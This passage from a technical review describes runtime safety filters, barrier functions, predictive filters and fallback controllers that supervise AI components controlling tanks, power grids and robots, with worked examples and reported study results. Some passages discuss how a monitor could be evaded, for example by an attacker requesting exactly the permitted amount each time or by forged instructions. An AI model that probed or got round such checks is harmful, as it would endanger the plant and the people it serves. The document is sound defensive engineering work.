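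At 9 m, *h* is 1 m, so the level may rise by at most 0.10 m in the next step. If the AI component proposes a rise of 0.15 m, the filter reduces it to 0.10 m. If the component keeps proposing 0.15 m, the level rises to 9.10 m, then 9.19 m, then 9.27 m. It passes 9.90 m after 22 steps, or nearly four minutes, and never reaches 10 m.

Below 8 m the filter does nothing, because even the tank's fastest rise, 0.2 m per step, is no more than a tenth of *h*. The designer chooses this fraction. If *h* could shrink by half per step, the filter would not act below 9.6 m, and it would then have to act more abruptly. A small fraction slows the approach to the limit but does not compensate for a faulty gauge.

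When an action contains several commands, the filter spreads the change among them. In the earlier example, a line rated at 100 MW carries 90 MW. Suppose the AI component now proposes 20 MW more from each of two generators. Each extra megawatt adds 0.5 MW to the line if it comes from generator A and 0.25 MW if it comes from generator B, so the flow would reach 105 MW. The nearest pair of commands that keeps the line within its rating is 12 MW more from A and 16 MW more from B. The filter cuts A's increase more because A has more effect on the line.

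The correction has reduced the total increase from 40 MW to 28 MW. If customers needed all 40 MW, it has replaced an overloaded line with a power shortage. The optimisation minimises the numerical change to the action, which may not minimise the change in its consequences.

### Commands that are weak, slow or indirect

Trimming works in the tank because the valve acts immediately. If only the slow pump can stop the rise, *h* = 10 − level is no longer a valid control barrier function, because it is still positive at some levels that are not recoverable.

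Ames and colleagues describe how to find a better *h*. The designer picks an evasive manoeuvre, simulates it from the current state, and sets *h* to the smallest margin the plant would have during the manoeuvre. For the tank, the manoeuvre is to start the pump, which gives *h* = 9.4 − level while the pump is off. This *h* reaches zero at the limit of recoverability from the previous section. The manoeuvre always meets the condition, so the filter has at least one command to choose.

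In a larger plant, the filter must also calculate how *h* responds to each state variable, which takes a lot of computation when there are many variables. Bajelani and van Heusden (2024) call limits on commands a notable challenge for this method, because such limits make it hard to find a barrier function or keep the optimisation solvable.

Sometimes a command affects the limited quantity only through intermediate steps. For example, a command that sets the speed of a valve motor controls how quickly the inflow changes, but does not change the inflow at once. Ames and colleagues then apply the rule twice. They define a second margin, *m* = d*h*/d*t* + *ph*, where *p* is a positive constant, and limit how fast *m* may shrink. As long as *m* starts at zero or above and stays there, d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*ph*, which is the original condition. If there are more intermediate steps, the rule has to be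 applied more times.

### Predictive safety filters

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, avoid having to find a barrier function for the whole plant. At each step, their filter searches for a plan of *N* commands, *u*<sub>0</sub> to *u*<sub>*N*−1</sub>:

minimise ‖*u*<sub>des</sub> − *u*<sub>0</sub>‖

subject to the following:

- each predicted state follows from the one before it according to the plant model;
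- every state and command in the plan stays within its limits;
- the last state lies in a safe end set, where a known controller can keep the plant safe from then on.

The plant carries out only *u*<sub>0</sub>, and the filter plans again at the next step. If the filter cannot find a full-length plan, it looks for one that is a step shorter, which exists because the rest of the last valid plan still leads to the end set. If this continues until no steps remain, the plant has reached the end set and the known controller takes over.

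Mehmood and colleagues' black-box Simplex also keeps a backup plan, but it can only accept or reject the AI component's command, whereas the predictive filter can adjust it.

In the tank with the fast valve, a predictive filter would allow the proposed 0.15 m rise from 9 m unchanged, because the valve can then close and the level can stay at 9.15 m. The barrier filter reduced the same command. The predictive filter therefore interferes less, but it may have very little margin left when it does act.

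Wabersich and Zeilinger account for errors in the model by tightening the limits progressively along the plan, because predictions get worse further ahead. With the settings in their example, the limits at the end of a 20-step plan are more than a third tighter than the real ones. They prove that, for any amount of tightening, the filter keeps the plant safe with a chosen probability if the model error is small enough and the filter can find a plan at the start.

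Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a learning algorithm that had to swing a simulated pendulum upright without overshooting by more than 5 degrees. With the filter, the algorithm succeeded after eight attempts and broke no limits, but it did break them when it ran without the filter. The theorem does not specify how small the model error has to be, so they ran simulations to choose how much to tighten the constraints. An engineer who does the same has a proof that suitable settings exist, but only simulation evidence that the chosen settings are suitable.

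### The largest safe set

Both kinds of filter may reject safe commands, because a barrier function or an end set usually covers only some of the states from which the plant can be saved. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds all of them. Let *l*(*x*) be the plant's present margin in state *x*, such as 10 m minus the level. Let *V*(*x*, *t*) be the smallest margin the plant would have during a given period under the best possible control. Choi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Learning of Safety Certificates*, give the equation for *V*, with time running backwards from zero:

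min{*l*(*x*) − *V*, ∂*V*/∂*t* + max<sub>*u*</sub> ∇*V* · *f*(*x*, *u*)} = 0, with *V*(*x*, 0) = *l*(*x*).

The function *f* gives the plant's rate of change under command *u*. The first term keeps *V* from exceeding the present margin, and the second follows the plant under the best command. The states where *V* ≥ 0 form the largest safe set for that period. Designers can include the worst disturbance within known bounds, which makes the calculation a game like the one used for shielding, but with continuous quantities.

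The usual way to solve the equation is to calculate *V* at every point of a grid. With 100 values per variable, a plant with two variables needs 10,000 points, and one with six needs a trillion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), a tutorial on the method, therefore describes direct use as intractable in most cases. *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) computes an approximate answer for some kinds of plant without storing the full table, and tests it on a small quadrotor. Even a modest power grid has far too many variables for a table, so a filter for one has to use a smaller safe set.

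### A barrier filter for power grids

*Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) applies control barrier functions to models that include the equations of the whole network. Its safety specification requires frequency to stay within 0.5 Hz of its normal value and voltage to stay between 95% and 105% of its nominal value.

Frequency fits the method fairly well because it follows the speed of the generators, which are too heavy to change speed instantly. The voltage at a bus, a point where lines and equipment connect, has no such inertia and takes whatever value balances the power flowing in and out at that moment. A standard barrier function needs a formula for how fast the protected quantity changes, and the grid model has none for voltage. Many earlier studies used simplified models that eliminated the bus voltages.

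Albustami and colleagues get the missing rate from the balance equations. As a toy example, suppose voltage *v* depends on a generator's internal state *e* and the load *w* through *v* = 1.02 + 0.1*e* − 0.2*w*. The balance must hold at every moment, so

d*v*/d*t* = 0.1 d*e*/d*t* − 0.2 d*w*/d*t*.

The filter can influence *e*, but it has to allow for how fast the load may change. A sudden jump in load moves the voltage before any command can take effect, so the theory covers only loads that change smoothly. The commands also pass through a chain of control equipment, so Albustami and colleagues had to apply the barrier rule three times for frequency and four or five times for voltage.

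While the grid runs, the filter adjusts the set points that an existing controller sends to the generators. The table shows simulation results for two standard test grids, the Kundur two-area system with four generators and the IEEE 39-bus system with ten. The voltage figures are the reported values of *h* converted into distances from the nearer voltage limit, as a percentage of nominal voltage. The frequency figures assume a 60 Hz grid.

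| Grid and event | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Kundur, load rises 5%, voltage only | 0.7% inside the limit | 2.2% inside |
| Kundur, load rises 5%, voltage and frequency | 4.5% outside | 1.6% inside |
| Kundur, loss of a generator | Frequency off by 0.66 Hz | Off by 0.62 Hz |
| 39-bus, loss of a generator | Frequency within its limits | The filter did not act |
| 39-bus, load rises 15% | 10.9% outside | 3.1% outside |
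| 39-bus, load rises 20% | Voltage collapses after 2.6 s | 4.1% outside, no collapse |

Preventing a collapse is a substantial benefit, even if the voltage is still outside its limits. But the filter turned an unsafe run into a safe one only in the second row. There is some reason for caution about that result, because in the first row the same load increase left the voltage inside its limits without the filter.

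The corrections were not always small. In both 39-bus voltage tests, the reported size of the correction implies that all ten voltage commands reached their limits at the same time. By then the filter was in effect controlling the grid's voltage, under conditions that its safety theorem does not cover.

The offline proof involves calculating the reachable set of the grid and filter together and checking that it contains no unsafe state. Albustami and colleagues proved this for two mild cases, in which the load rose by 2% and stayed close to its forecast. One proof covers voltage on the Kundur system for 1.5 seconds, and the other covers frequency on the 39-bus system for 2.5 seconds, where the generators' frequencies stayed at least 0.4 Hz inside the limit.

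These proofs show that the grid stays safe in mild conditions, but not that the filter's corrections are what keep it safe, because the calculation doesn't use the command the filter actually chooses. It assumes either that the filter does nothing or that it may send any command within the permitted range.

The theory also leaves out abrupt changes in behaviour, such as those caused by dead bands and by hard limiters, which stop equipment at a maximum value. Albustami and colleagues designed their tests to avoid these changes, and they treat the loss of a generator as two smooth periods with a switch between them. Equipment is most likely to hit its limiters during severe events, which is also when operators would most want a guarantee.

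The filter's coverage is also limited. On the 39-bus system, it supervised voltage at only seven buses, because a bus without its own generator has no local means of voltage control and some generator buses started outside the limits. On a 140-bus network, the preparatory calculation did not finish in a practical amount of time.

### When no command is good enough

Suppose the water in the tank is at 9.5 m and rain adds 0.08 m per step whatever the valve does. The barrier condition allows a rise of only 0.05 m, so no valve command meets it. The fallback controller can still keep the tank safe by starting the pump now, because the water will rise by 0.24 m before the pump takes effect and peak at 9.74 m. A filter that finds no acceptable command should hand over to the fallback controller immediately, while the tank still has room.

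Albustami and colleagues give an exact test for this situation. The test sets each command to whichever end of its range best helps meet the condition, assumes the worst disturbance, and checks whether the condition holds. But it checks only one condition at a time. If one limit requires a valve to be at least 60% open and another requires it to be at most 40% open, each condition can pass the test even though the filter can't find a command that satisfies both.

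Their filter avoids getting stuck by softening the conditions. It may miss a condition by an amount *ξ*, called slack, at a price set by a constant *κ*:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖² + *κξ*².

This problem always has a solution, but the solution may be unsafe. With *κ* = 100, a softened filter on the tank at 9 m would reduce the proposed 0.15 m to about 0.1005 m, even though 0.10 m was available, because a slight violation allows a slightly smaller change to the proposal. If the AI component kept proposing 0.15 m, the level would eventually settle at 10.015 m with *κ* = 100 and at 11.5 m with *κ* = 1.

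Albustami and colleagues prove a bound on how far a system can exceed its safety limit. In the tank, the level can exceed its limit by at most ten times the largest slack, because *h* may shrink by up to a tenth per step. Designers could lower the limit by that amount, but only if they knew the largest slack in advance.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) use softening more cautiously in *Predictive control barrier functions*. They warn that even small departures from the model can make a predictive filter fail, so they add a second, softened optimization problem. This problem always has a solution, which steers the plant back to states where the original filter works. The plant may break its limits on the way back, so the method offers recovery but does not replace the original guarantee.

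### When to reject instead

Correction suits commands that can take any value in a range, such as valve positions and generator outputs. A circuit breaker can only be open or closed, so if a filter calculates "60% closed", the result is not a valid command.

Correcting individual commands is more dangerous when they form a sequence of switching actions. Suppose an AI component tries to move a hospital from line A to line B by closing B's breaker and then opening A's. If closing B would overload it, a filter that checks each command separately might remove that step but allow the next, because opening A breaks no limit on line loading. The hospital would then lose its supply. Carrying out the original plan or doing nothing might have been better. Unless the specification covers the whole sequence, the checker should accept or reject the sequence as a unit.

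The same can happen with continuous commands that need to be adjusted together. If a filter reduces the flow of cooling water to protect a pipe but leaves the steam flow unchanged, the equipment may overheat. A joint limit on steam and cooling water would prevent this, but someone has to specify it in advance.

A very large correction is also a reason to reject. When a proposal differs from the nearest safe command by a few percent, the AI component has probably miscalculated a margin. When the difference is large, the component may be working from a false measurement or a forged instruction, and the nearest safe command still takes the plant as far in the wrong direction as the rules allow. In the trimmed valve example, repeated demands for 0.15 m brought the tank to 9.90 m without breaking the rule. Rejection would stop a faulty component, and a run of rejections would alert an operator,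 but it would not stop an attacker who knew the rule and asked for exactly the permitted amount each time.

A sensible design might therefore correct small errors in continuous commands and reject everything else, including any command that can be corrected only by relaxing a constraint (adding slack). When no acceptable command exists, rejection is only as safe as the fallback controller that takes over.

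## How fallback controllers are designed

If a metal press's controller fails, a brake stops the press, which stays harmless until someone restarts it. A power grid has no such safe resting state. Opening every breaker would protect the equipment but cut off the hospitals and pumping stations that depend on the grid, so a fallback controller has to keep the grid supplying power.

A *fail-safe* design puts the plant into a state that stays safe without further control when something fails. A *fail-operational* design keeps the essential service running, often at a reduced level. This is usually harder, because the fallback controller must keep making correct decisions for as long as the failure lasts.

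Many systems can be shut down safely only for a limited time. A hospital with ten minutes of battery power can safely lose its grid supply if its generators start within those ten minutes. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues describe an insulin pump controlled by a neural network. Too much insulin makes blood glucose dangerously low, and the pump cannot remove insulin it has delivered, so the fallback controller turns the pump off. Glucose should stay between 4 and 11 mmol/L, but the test for recoverable states covers only the lower limit. If the pump stays off for long enough, a diabetic patient's glucose will exceed the upper limit.

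Slagel and colleagues' drone fallbacks apply the same idea to a system that cannot stop. In an earlier version of their work, the fallback braked a drone to a standstill. In the newer version, a drone following another slows to a minimum speed, and a fixed-wing aircraft turns back when it nears the edge of its permitted airspace.

### States, reserves and separation

The fallback controller has to work from every state in which the checker may switch to it, including some that it would never have produced itself, as the proof for recoverable states requires. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an AI component that sets the output of 48 generators on a simulated grid. When the checker rejects a proposal, automatic generation control (AGC), the conventional form of secondary frequency control, takes over. Shamseldein argues that falling back to AGC limits the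 worst case to the industry's normal standard.

That argument is incomplete because AGC normally starts from a grid that it has been running. If the AI component has already pushed several generators to their limits, AGC starts from a worse position and may do worse than usual. Shamseldein's checker predicts frequency for only one second after an action, far less time than secondary control needs, so it can't show that AGC would recover.

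The fallback controller also needs capacity that the AI component has not used up. Suppose a grid has ten generators of 100 MW each and a demand of 700 MW. The cheapest plan might run seven of them at full output, but if one fails, the other six cannot make up the loss. If eight run at 87.5 MW each and one fails, the other seven can cover the loss by adding 12.5 MW each. The safety specification therefore has to require the eighth generator, or an AI component that minimises cost will tend to switch it off. If each generator can increase its output by only 5 MW per minute, adding 12.5 MW takes two and a half minutes, so the grid also needs faster reserves.

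Finally, the fallback controller should share as little as possible with the AI component and the checker. Ideally it runs on its own computer, with its own sensors, power supply and connection to the actuators. Some sharing is easy to overlook. In Shamseldein's design, the AI component and AGC are different programs, but both respond to measured frequency and power flows between regions, so one false measurement can make both act wrongly. One simulator produced the AI component's training data and supplies the checker's grid model. An error in that model could lead the AI component to propose a bad action and the checker to accept it.

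### Taking over by default

A crashed checker cannot trigger a switch to the fallback controller, so engineers let the AI component keep control only while new approvals keep arriving. For the tank, each approval could expire when the next verdict is due. A simple timer, separate from the checker, starts the pump if no new approval has arrived by then, whether because the checker crashed, a cable was cut or the check was slow.

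The timer can fail too, so fail-safe designs often use hardware that moves to a safe position when it loses power, such as a valve that a spring closes. A fail-operational plant may have no such position. Generators that lose contact with a central controller can hold their last set points while their own governors continue to respond to frequency. Someone still has to restore central control before demand changes too much.

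Stale data can be more dangerous than missing data because the check may still pass. If a reading from the tank is a minute old, the water may be 1.2 m higher than the reading shows. The checker should reject measurements older than a set limit, but this does not catch a jammed gauge that keeps sending 8.5 m with a new time stamp. Comparing the gauge's readings with a second gauge, or with the measured inflow, would catch this fault.

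A fallback controller should not take over every time a signal is missing. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a robot assisted by a nearby server, which runs a learned model that ranks possible actions by likely success and risk. A separate checker on the robot decides which actions are allowed. If the ranking arrives too late or the link fails, the robot continues without it, and the checker enforces the same limits.

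The reported timeout rate shows why this is useful. With a limit of 300 milliseconds, 0.4% of decisions timed out. A robot that made six decisions a second and stopped at every timeout would stop about once every 40 seconds. The real timeout rate may be higher, since Zhong and colleagues also report that the slowest 1% of decisions took at least 310 milliseconds.

### Avoiding a jolt at the handover

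A sudden change of controller can itself disturb the plant. If the AI component holds a valve 70% open and the fallback controller would set it to 20%, an immediate switch could send a pressure wave down the pipe.

A fallback controller that responds to accumulated error can overcorrect when it takes over if it keeps adding up error while idle. Suppose the controller is designed to close a valve by 0.1 percentage points per second for each centimetre that the water is above target. While the controller is idle, the AI component deliberately keeps the water 5 cm above target for ten minutes. The accumulated correction reaches 300 percentage points, three times the valve's whole range. On taking over, the controller would immediately close the valve fully and keep it closed long after the level had returned to normal.

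The standard remedy is to make the idle controller follow the commands that the plant receives. The controller continually resets its stored correction so that its output would match the current valve position. At the handover, its output starts from 70% and moves towards 20% at a chosen rate.

The checker has to account for the time a gradual transfer takes. If easing in the fallback controller delays its effect on the tank by ten seconds, the threshold for accepting further filling drops from 9.16 m to 8.96 m. Designers can also allow both a gradual transfer for a missed deadline and an abrupt one for an emergency.

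### When to give control back

In the original Simplex design, according to Phan and colleagues, an AI component that proposed an unrecoverable action would stay off until someone re-enabled it by hand. This rule is cautious, but it leaves the plant on its less capable controller until then.

Returning control to the AI component as soon as the plant is back inside the threshold also causes a problem, because the fallback controller can end up taking over repeatedly. In the tank, the pump would lower the water slightly below 9.16 m, the AI component would resume filling, and the next check would start the pump again. Such frequent starts can overheat the pump's motor.

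One solution, from Phan and colleagues, requires extra distance from danger before the AI component gets control back. They tested it on a simulated rover that drives among obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s and chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. At top speed, the fallback controller takes over if the next step would leave less than 0.41 m to an obstacle. That distance includes 0.2 m for braking, 0.2 m of clearance and 0.01 m for parts of an obstacle that the sensors may miss. The AI component gets control back only at 0.81 m or more. The rover needs five steps to cover the extra 0.4 m, so no new takeover can occur for at least four steps.

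The same method works for the tank. If the designer wants at least a minute between a return and the next takeover, the water must first fall another 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 m, to 7.96 m.

Phan and colleagues' other solution simulates the plant under the AI component for a set number of steps and returns control to that component only if no takeover would occur in that time. This can return control earlier when the AI component is about to move the plant away from danger, but the simulation must model disturbances correctly. Phan and colleagues also assume that both controllers can observe the plant's full state.

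A mistake in either rule should reduce performance but not safety, provided that the checker continues to test every action. A minimum dwell time, a period during which a controller must stay in charge, should therefore apply only to the fallback controller. Requiring the fallback to run for at least ten minutes prevents rapid switching, but the same requirement for the AI component would stop the checker from intervening when needed.

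Slagel and colleagues prove a general rule for switching in both directions between the AI component and the fallback controller. The fallback controller has its own stopping condition, and whenever that condition is met, the plant must already satisfy the condition for running the AI component. In one example, a drone moves out of the way of an oncoming aircraft and resumes its route once the aircraft is far enough behind. They prove that the drone never gets too close to the aircraft and that control can return to the AI component in at least one possible course of events, but they don't prove that it returns in all of them.

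None of these rules depends on why the AI component misbehaved. If it was acting on a forged instruction, it may propose the same action as soon as it regains control. Phan and colleagues deal with ordinary errors by retraining the neural network while the fallback controller is in charge. The network keeps proposing actions that the plant does not carry out, and training penalises the unrecoverable ones. Before retraining, the rover's network triggered a takeover in 100 of 1,000 test runs. After about 71,000 updates, it did so in 8, and the number of runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

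An AI component may come to depend on the fallback controller if it never learns during training that its actions were rejected. In another experiment, networks learned to balance a simulated pendulum. In one version, the fallback controller replaced every unrecoverable action with its own, and the network learned only from the replacement. These networks later proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. Networks that had been penalized for unrecoverable actions proposed none in any run.

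Retraining only teaches the network to avoid actions that the checker rejects. It does not correct the checker's mistakes or fix a compromised agent. After a suspected attack, requiring a person to re-enable the AI component seems worth the delay.

### Four designs

Shamseldein's fallback is conventional frequency control (automatic generation control, or AGC), which has the advantage of being familiar to grid operators. The generators' own governors also keep running no matter which controller sets the outputs, so the grid has some automatic response even during the handover. But the developers adjusted the AI component until the checker approved nearly all of its proposals, so AGC rarely had to take over. Good results for the whole system are therefore weak evidence of how well AGC handles a takeover.

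*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) uses an optimisation program as the fallback controller for a local electricity network. The program solves an optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest settings for generators, batteries and other equipment that meet the network's limits in the current period. It takes over when uncertainty is high, as shown by strong disagreement among several neural networks that predict how well the AI component's action will turn out. Such disagreement suggests that conditions differ from those in training.

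To set the threshold, Zhang collected simulated states in which the AI component did much worse than a reference controller, and chose what share of them the trigger could miss. If there were 200 such states and the tolerance was 0.10, the threshold would let 20 of them pass. A lower tolerance catches more bad states but also causes more takeovers:

| Miss tolerance | Test episodes in which the fallback ran | Share of the excess constraint cost it removed |
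|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 0.20 | 61.5% | 88.0% |

The excess here is how much larger the AI component's penalty for breaking limits is than the reference controller's in the critical states. Removing most of it is a good result. But a fallback controller that runs in three-quarters of episodes is handling much of normal operation, so it is reasonable to ask what the AI component adds.

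The trigger also cannot guarantee safety, because the neural networks can agree on an unsafe action. It should therefore supplement a check of the action, not replace it. The fallback controller receives the same measurements as the AI component. If an attacker has altered them, the networks may detect something unusual, but the optimisation still uses false data.

Looking only one period ahead is another weakness. A battery of the size in Zhang's first test network holds 2 MWh and can deliver 0.5 MW, so it lasts four hours at full power. If discharging it is the cheapest choice from 2 p.m. onwards, it may be empty at 6 p.m., just as demand peaks. Each hourly solution can satisfy every limit while together they lead to an unrecoverable state. Zhang's rule also uses the same threshold for switching to the fallback and switching back, so control could alternate every hour if the uncertainty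 stayed close to that threshold.

When supply cannot meet demand, the fallback controller has to decide who loses power. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes rotating the cuts among customers while protecting loads such as clinics and lifts. The fallback chooses generator outputs without machine learning and applies an *N-1 check*, which tests whether the grid would stay within its limits after losing any single line or generator.

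In Mushkani's simulated day, the original controller and the fallback each left 76.51 MWh of demand unserved, but the fallback shifted losses away from customers with medical or accessibility needs. Their losses fell from 49.72 to 14.22 MWh, while other customers' losses rose from 26.78 to 62.29 MWh. Relative to demand, customers with medical or accessibility needs went from losing 5.61 times as much as other customers to losing 0.69 times as much.

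The data are synthetic, and Mushkani held the total constant to isolate the effect on each group, so the result does not show that the fallback is as efficient as the original controller. The original controller's cost function also put the protected group at a disadvantage from the start. The example does show that a grid can stay within all its electrical limits while the fallback makes a very bad choice about whom to cut off, so the safety specification has to cover that choice too.

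Zhong and colleagues use an ordered ladder of responses when the checker finds no acceptable action for a robot:

1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance for every state in which the robot may operate.
2. Reverse to the most recent position from which an acceptable action existed.
3. Plan again, with more candidate actions and a shorter horizon.
4. Ask a person to take control remotely.

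The checker accepts an action only if the robot can still brake safely afterwards, so braking, the first response, is always available as long as the model of the robot and its surroundings is right. The later responses aim to get the robot working again. In 600 simulated episodes, the full system had a fallback rate of 8% and a human intervention rate of 12%. Zhong and colleagues, who work for a robotics company, report these rates alongside the collision rate because a robot that constantly stops would rarely collide but would be of little use.

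A grid could use the ladder only with a different first response, such as holding a conservative dispatch with plenty of reserve. The choice among the four designs depends mainly on what the plant has to keep doing:

| Design | What continues | What triggers it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional frequency control | Full supply, with ordinary control | A rejected proposal | When a proposal passes |
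| One-period optimal power flow | Full supply, if a solution exists | High uncertainty | When uncertainty falls below the same threshold |
| Rotating curtailment | Supply to protected loads, partial supply to others | Harm or risk above a set limit, or an operator's order | Within 4 hours, 72 hours or 30 days, depending on who ordered it |
| Stop, recover, replan, call a human | Nothing until the robot recovers | No acceptable action | When an acceptable action exists or a person takes over |

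### When the backup fails too

If the fallback controller fails, the protection system is the last defence. Suppose each fails on 1 demand in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1 demand in a million (0.001 × 0.001).

Now suppose that 5% of each system's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a shared gauge or a flooded cable duct. Shared causes disable both systems on 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 of demands. Independent failures add (0.95 × 0.001)², or about 0.0000009. Both systems therefore fail together about 5 times in 100,000 demands, about fifty times as often as before. On a plant with 20 demands a year, that is once in about 1,000 years instead of once in 50,000.

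Put differently, a protection system that normally fails once in 1,000 demands fails about once in 20 when the fallback controller has just failed. The 5% is only an illustration, but the calculation shows where improvements would help:

| Case | Demands per million on which both fail |
|---|---|
| No shared causes | 1 |
| 5% of failures have a shared cause | 51 |
| Same, but the protection system has a tenth as many independent failures | 50 |
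| 1% of failures have a shared cause | 11 |

A much more reliable protection system makes almost no difference while the shared causes of failure remain, and separating the two systems helps far more. In the tank, the fallback controller could use an ultrasonic gauge and start the pump, while the protection system uses a float switch and closes the inlet. Different power supplies and maintenance crews would remove more shared causes, though one flood could still disable everything in the building.

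### Keeping a rarely used fallback ready

A common objection is that a fallback controller becomes less reliable when it is seldom needed. Pumps seize, settings go out of date as the plant changes, and staff forget the procedure. Better AI components make this worse because they trigger the fallback less often. In the insulin-pump simulations of Phan and colleagues, 250 of the first 400 runs triggered a takeover, but after retraining, none of the remaining 9,600 did.

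Regular tests can find hidden faults in equipment, but they may need to be frequent. Suppose a standby pump develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average. With yearly tests, a fault goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the pump is unavailable about 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to 0.4%. Reaching the 1 in 1,000 assumed above requires a test about once a week.

A fallback that passes a test on a quiet day may still fail in a storm. Mushkani calls for simulations and drills before deployment and periodic drills afterwards. It also helps to let the fallback controller run the plant for part of every week, so that staff notice when its settings no longer suit the plant. That gives up some of the AI component's benefit, and operators need to choose times when a bad handover would do little harm. A later section covers real fallback failures, which are a better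 guide to what such tests miss.

### People as the fallback

A person who has to take over when the checker rejects an action may need minutes to understand what is happening, especially if an AI component has been running the plant for months.

The tank's threshold of 9.16 m is low enough only if the pump starts as soon as the checker orders it. If a person needs five minutes to respond and start the pump, the water could rise another 6 m, so the threshold would have to drop to 3.16 m. For the person to be an adequate fallback, two-thirds of the tank would have to stay empty.

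Power grids allow even less time. Shamseldein notes that when solar panels, batteries and other equipment connected through inverters replace heavy rotating generators, frequency changes happen in hundreds of milliseconds instead of seconds, too fast for operators to respond. The fallback for these events has to be automatic.

A person can still be the right choice later in the sequence. Zhong and colleagues' robot stops before it asks for help, so the operator has time to look around. A fail-operational plant needs a fallback controller that can hold it steady until someone is ready. If an engineer may take two hours to arrive, a fallback with 30 minutes of battery power is not enough.

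Mushkani similarly divides authority by time limit. A duty engineer can switch to the fallback for up to four hours, a city official for up to 72 hours, and a civic board for up to 30 days. The engineer can therefore respond without waiting for a meeting, but longer interruptions need wider review.

### When operators want to turn the checker off

Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof covers tampering by the programs it checks. Plant staff can often disable the monitor, and a poor fallback controller gives them a reason to do so.

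Suppose a checker causes 40 takeovers a year, 36 of them unnecessary, and each stops production for two hours. The plant loses 80 hours of output. Staff see every stoppage but cannot see the accidents that the four necessary takeovers prevented. If the fallback controller kept the plant running at 80% of normal output, the same takeovers would lose the equivalent of only 16 hours. Improving the fallback may therefore do more to stop staff from switching off the checker than a rule against disabling it.

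The robot simulations show how this pressure can arise. Adding only the checker to the basic system cut collisions from 18% to 4% of episodes, but the robot got stuck more often, up from 12% to 17% of episodes, and its success rate barely changed, from 54% to 55%. Someone paid by the number of completed tasks would see little benefit. Adding the learned ranking as well, which improved the proposals, raised the success rate to 62% and lowered the stuck rate to 9%, while collisions stayed low at 3%.

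Designers can also decide what happens when staff turn off the checker. If the AI component stays in control, staff can sacrifice safety for output when they are most frustrated. If control passes to the fallback controller instead, they can repair or test the checker without ever running the AI component unchecked.

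## Measured checking times and what faster checks leave out

A check is useful only if it finishes while the fallback controller can still keep the plant safe. The available time must cover four steps: sensors measure the plant's state, the AI component proposes an action, the checker tests it, and the actuators carry out the action or its replacement.

The tank's threshold of 9.16 m applies only if the AI component proposes its action instantly. If a language-model agent needs 5 seconds to write its proposal, the threshold drops to 9.06 m.

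The time left for checking limits the check's coverage, which has four parts:

| Part of coverage | Narrow check | Wide check |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Line overloads | Overloads, voltage, frequency and oscillations |
| Disturbances | None | Loss of any two lines |
| Look-ahead | One second | Until the evening peak |
| Model detail | One generator standing for all of them | Every generator and its controls |

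Extending a check in several ways at once multiplies the computing it needs. Simulating 20 seconds instead of one, for each of 233 possible line outages instead of only the intact grid, takes about 4,660 times as much computing, and a more detailed model would need even more.

### A two-stage check for a power grid

Shamseldein's checker runs in a few milliseconds and is fairly narrow in all four respects. It protects a simulated grid with 140 buses, 233 lines and 48 generators, modelled on north-eastern North America. The AI component adjusts the generators' outputs every 0.1 seconds, and conventional frequency control (AGC) is the fallback.

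The checker begins with line flows. It uses a table *H* that gives the number of megawatts each line gains when a generator produces one more megawatt, like the 0.5 and 0.25 in the earlier example with generators A and B:

new flow = measured flow + *H* × change in generation.

Building this table from the grid's current state and applying it takes about 2 milliseconds. The method is fast because it treats the grid as linear, so doubling the change in generation doubles the predicted change in flow. A full alternating-current (AC) power flow solves the nonlinear equations instead. When Shamseldein compared the two, the worst error for a 300 MW change in generation was 3.3 MW. A test of 200 random changes gave larger errors, so the recommended safety margin is about 10 MW. The lines' emergency ratings are 600 to 1,400 MW, so the margin uses less than 2% of any line's capacity. The errors grow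 quickly for larger changes and near voltage collapse.

This stage also caps changes in generator output at 300 MW per 0.1-second step. The cap keeps the linear model accurate, but it is not a realistic ramp limit because large generators cannot change output nearly that fast. Shamseldein also mentions voltage limits, but the published algorithm tests only flows at this stage.

Next, the checker predicts frequency by treating all 48 generators as a single spinning machine. The machine slows down when customers draw more power than the turbines supply, and slows faster if it has less inertia. Simulating one second of this takes less than a millisecond. The checker rejects the proposal if frequency would fall below 59.4 Hz, where automatic load shedding begins, or change faster than 0.5 Hz per second.

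With these settings, the 59.4 Hz test adds very little when the grid starts at its normal 60 Hz. A fall of 0.5 Hz per second reaches only 59.5 Hz within the simulated second, so any proposal that could reach 59.4 Hz would already fail the rate test. A fall of 0.4 Hz per second passes both tests at first, although it would reach 59.4 Hz after 1.5 seconds. Repeated checks would detect this about half a second into the fall, leaving one second, which is far too little time for AGC.

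The single-machine model also cannot detect oscillations between regions. Suppose the generators in New York run at 60.2 Hz while those in New England run at 59.8 Hz, and half an oscillation later they have swapped. If the two groups have equal inertia, the average stays at 60 Hz, so the model shows a steady grid while power surges back and forth along the lines between them.

On Shamseldein's grid, the main oscillation of this kind repeats about 1.9 times a second. Without a frequency controller, its damping ratio is 0.0098, so it takes about 6 seconds to shrink by half. Conventional control raises the ratio to 0.0222, which cuts the time to under 3 seconds. In the same analysis, the AI component adds no damping, but the method cannot properly represent a controller that responds to the last 3.2 seconds of history. So nobody knows whether this AI component damps the oscillation or strengthens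 it, and the checker would accept its proposals either way.

### What the closed-loop results show

Shamseldein ran 22 simulated episodes of 40 seconds each, mostly with random jumps in demand:

| Measure | Conventional control | AI component with checker |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest frequency | 59.407 Hz | 59.407 Hz |
| Accumulated area control error | 0.26 ± 0.82 MW·s | About 0 |
| Damping ratio measured in the episodes | 0.0051 | 0.0019 |
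| Generation cost | $11.47 million | $11.69 million |
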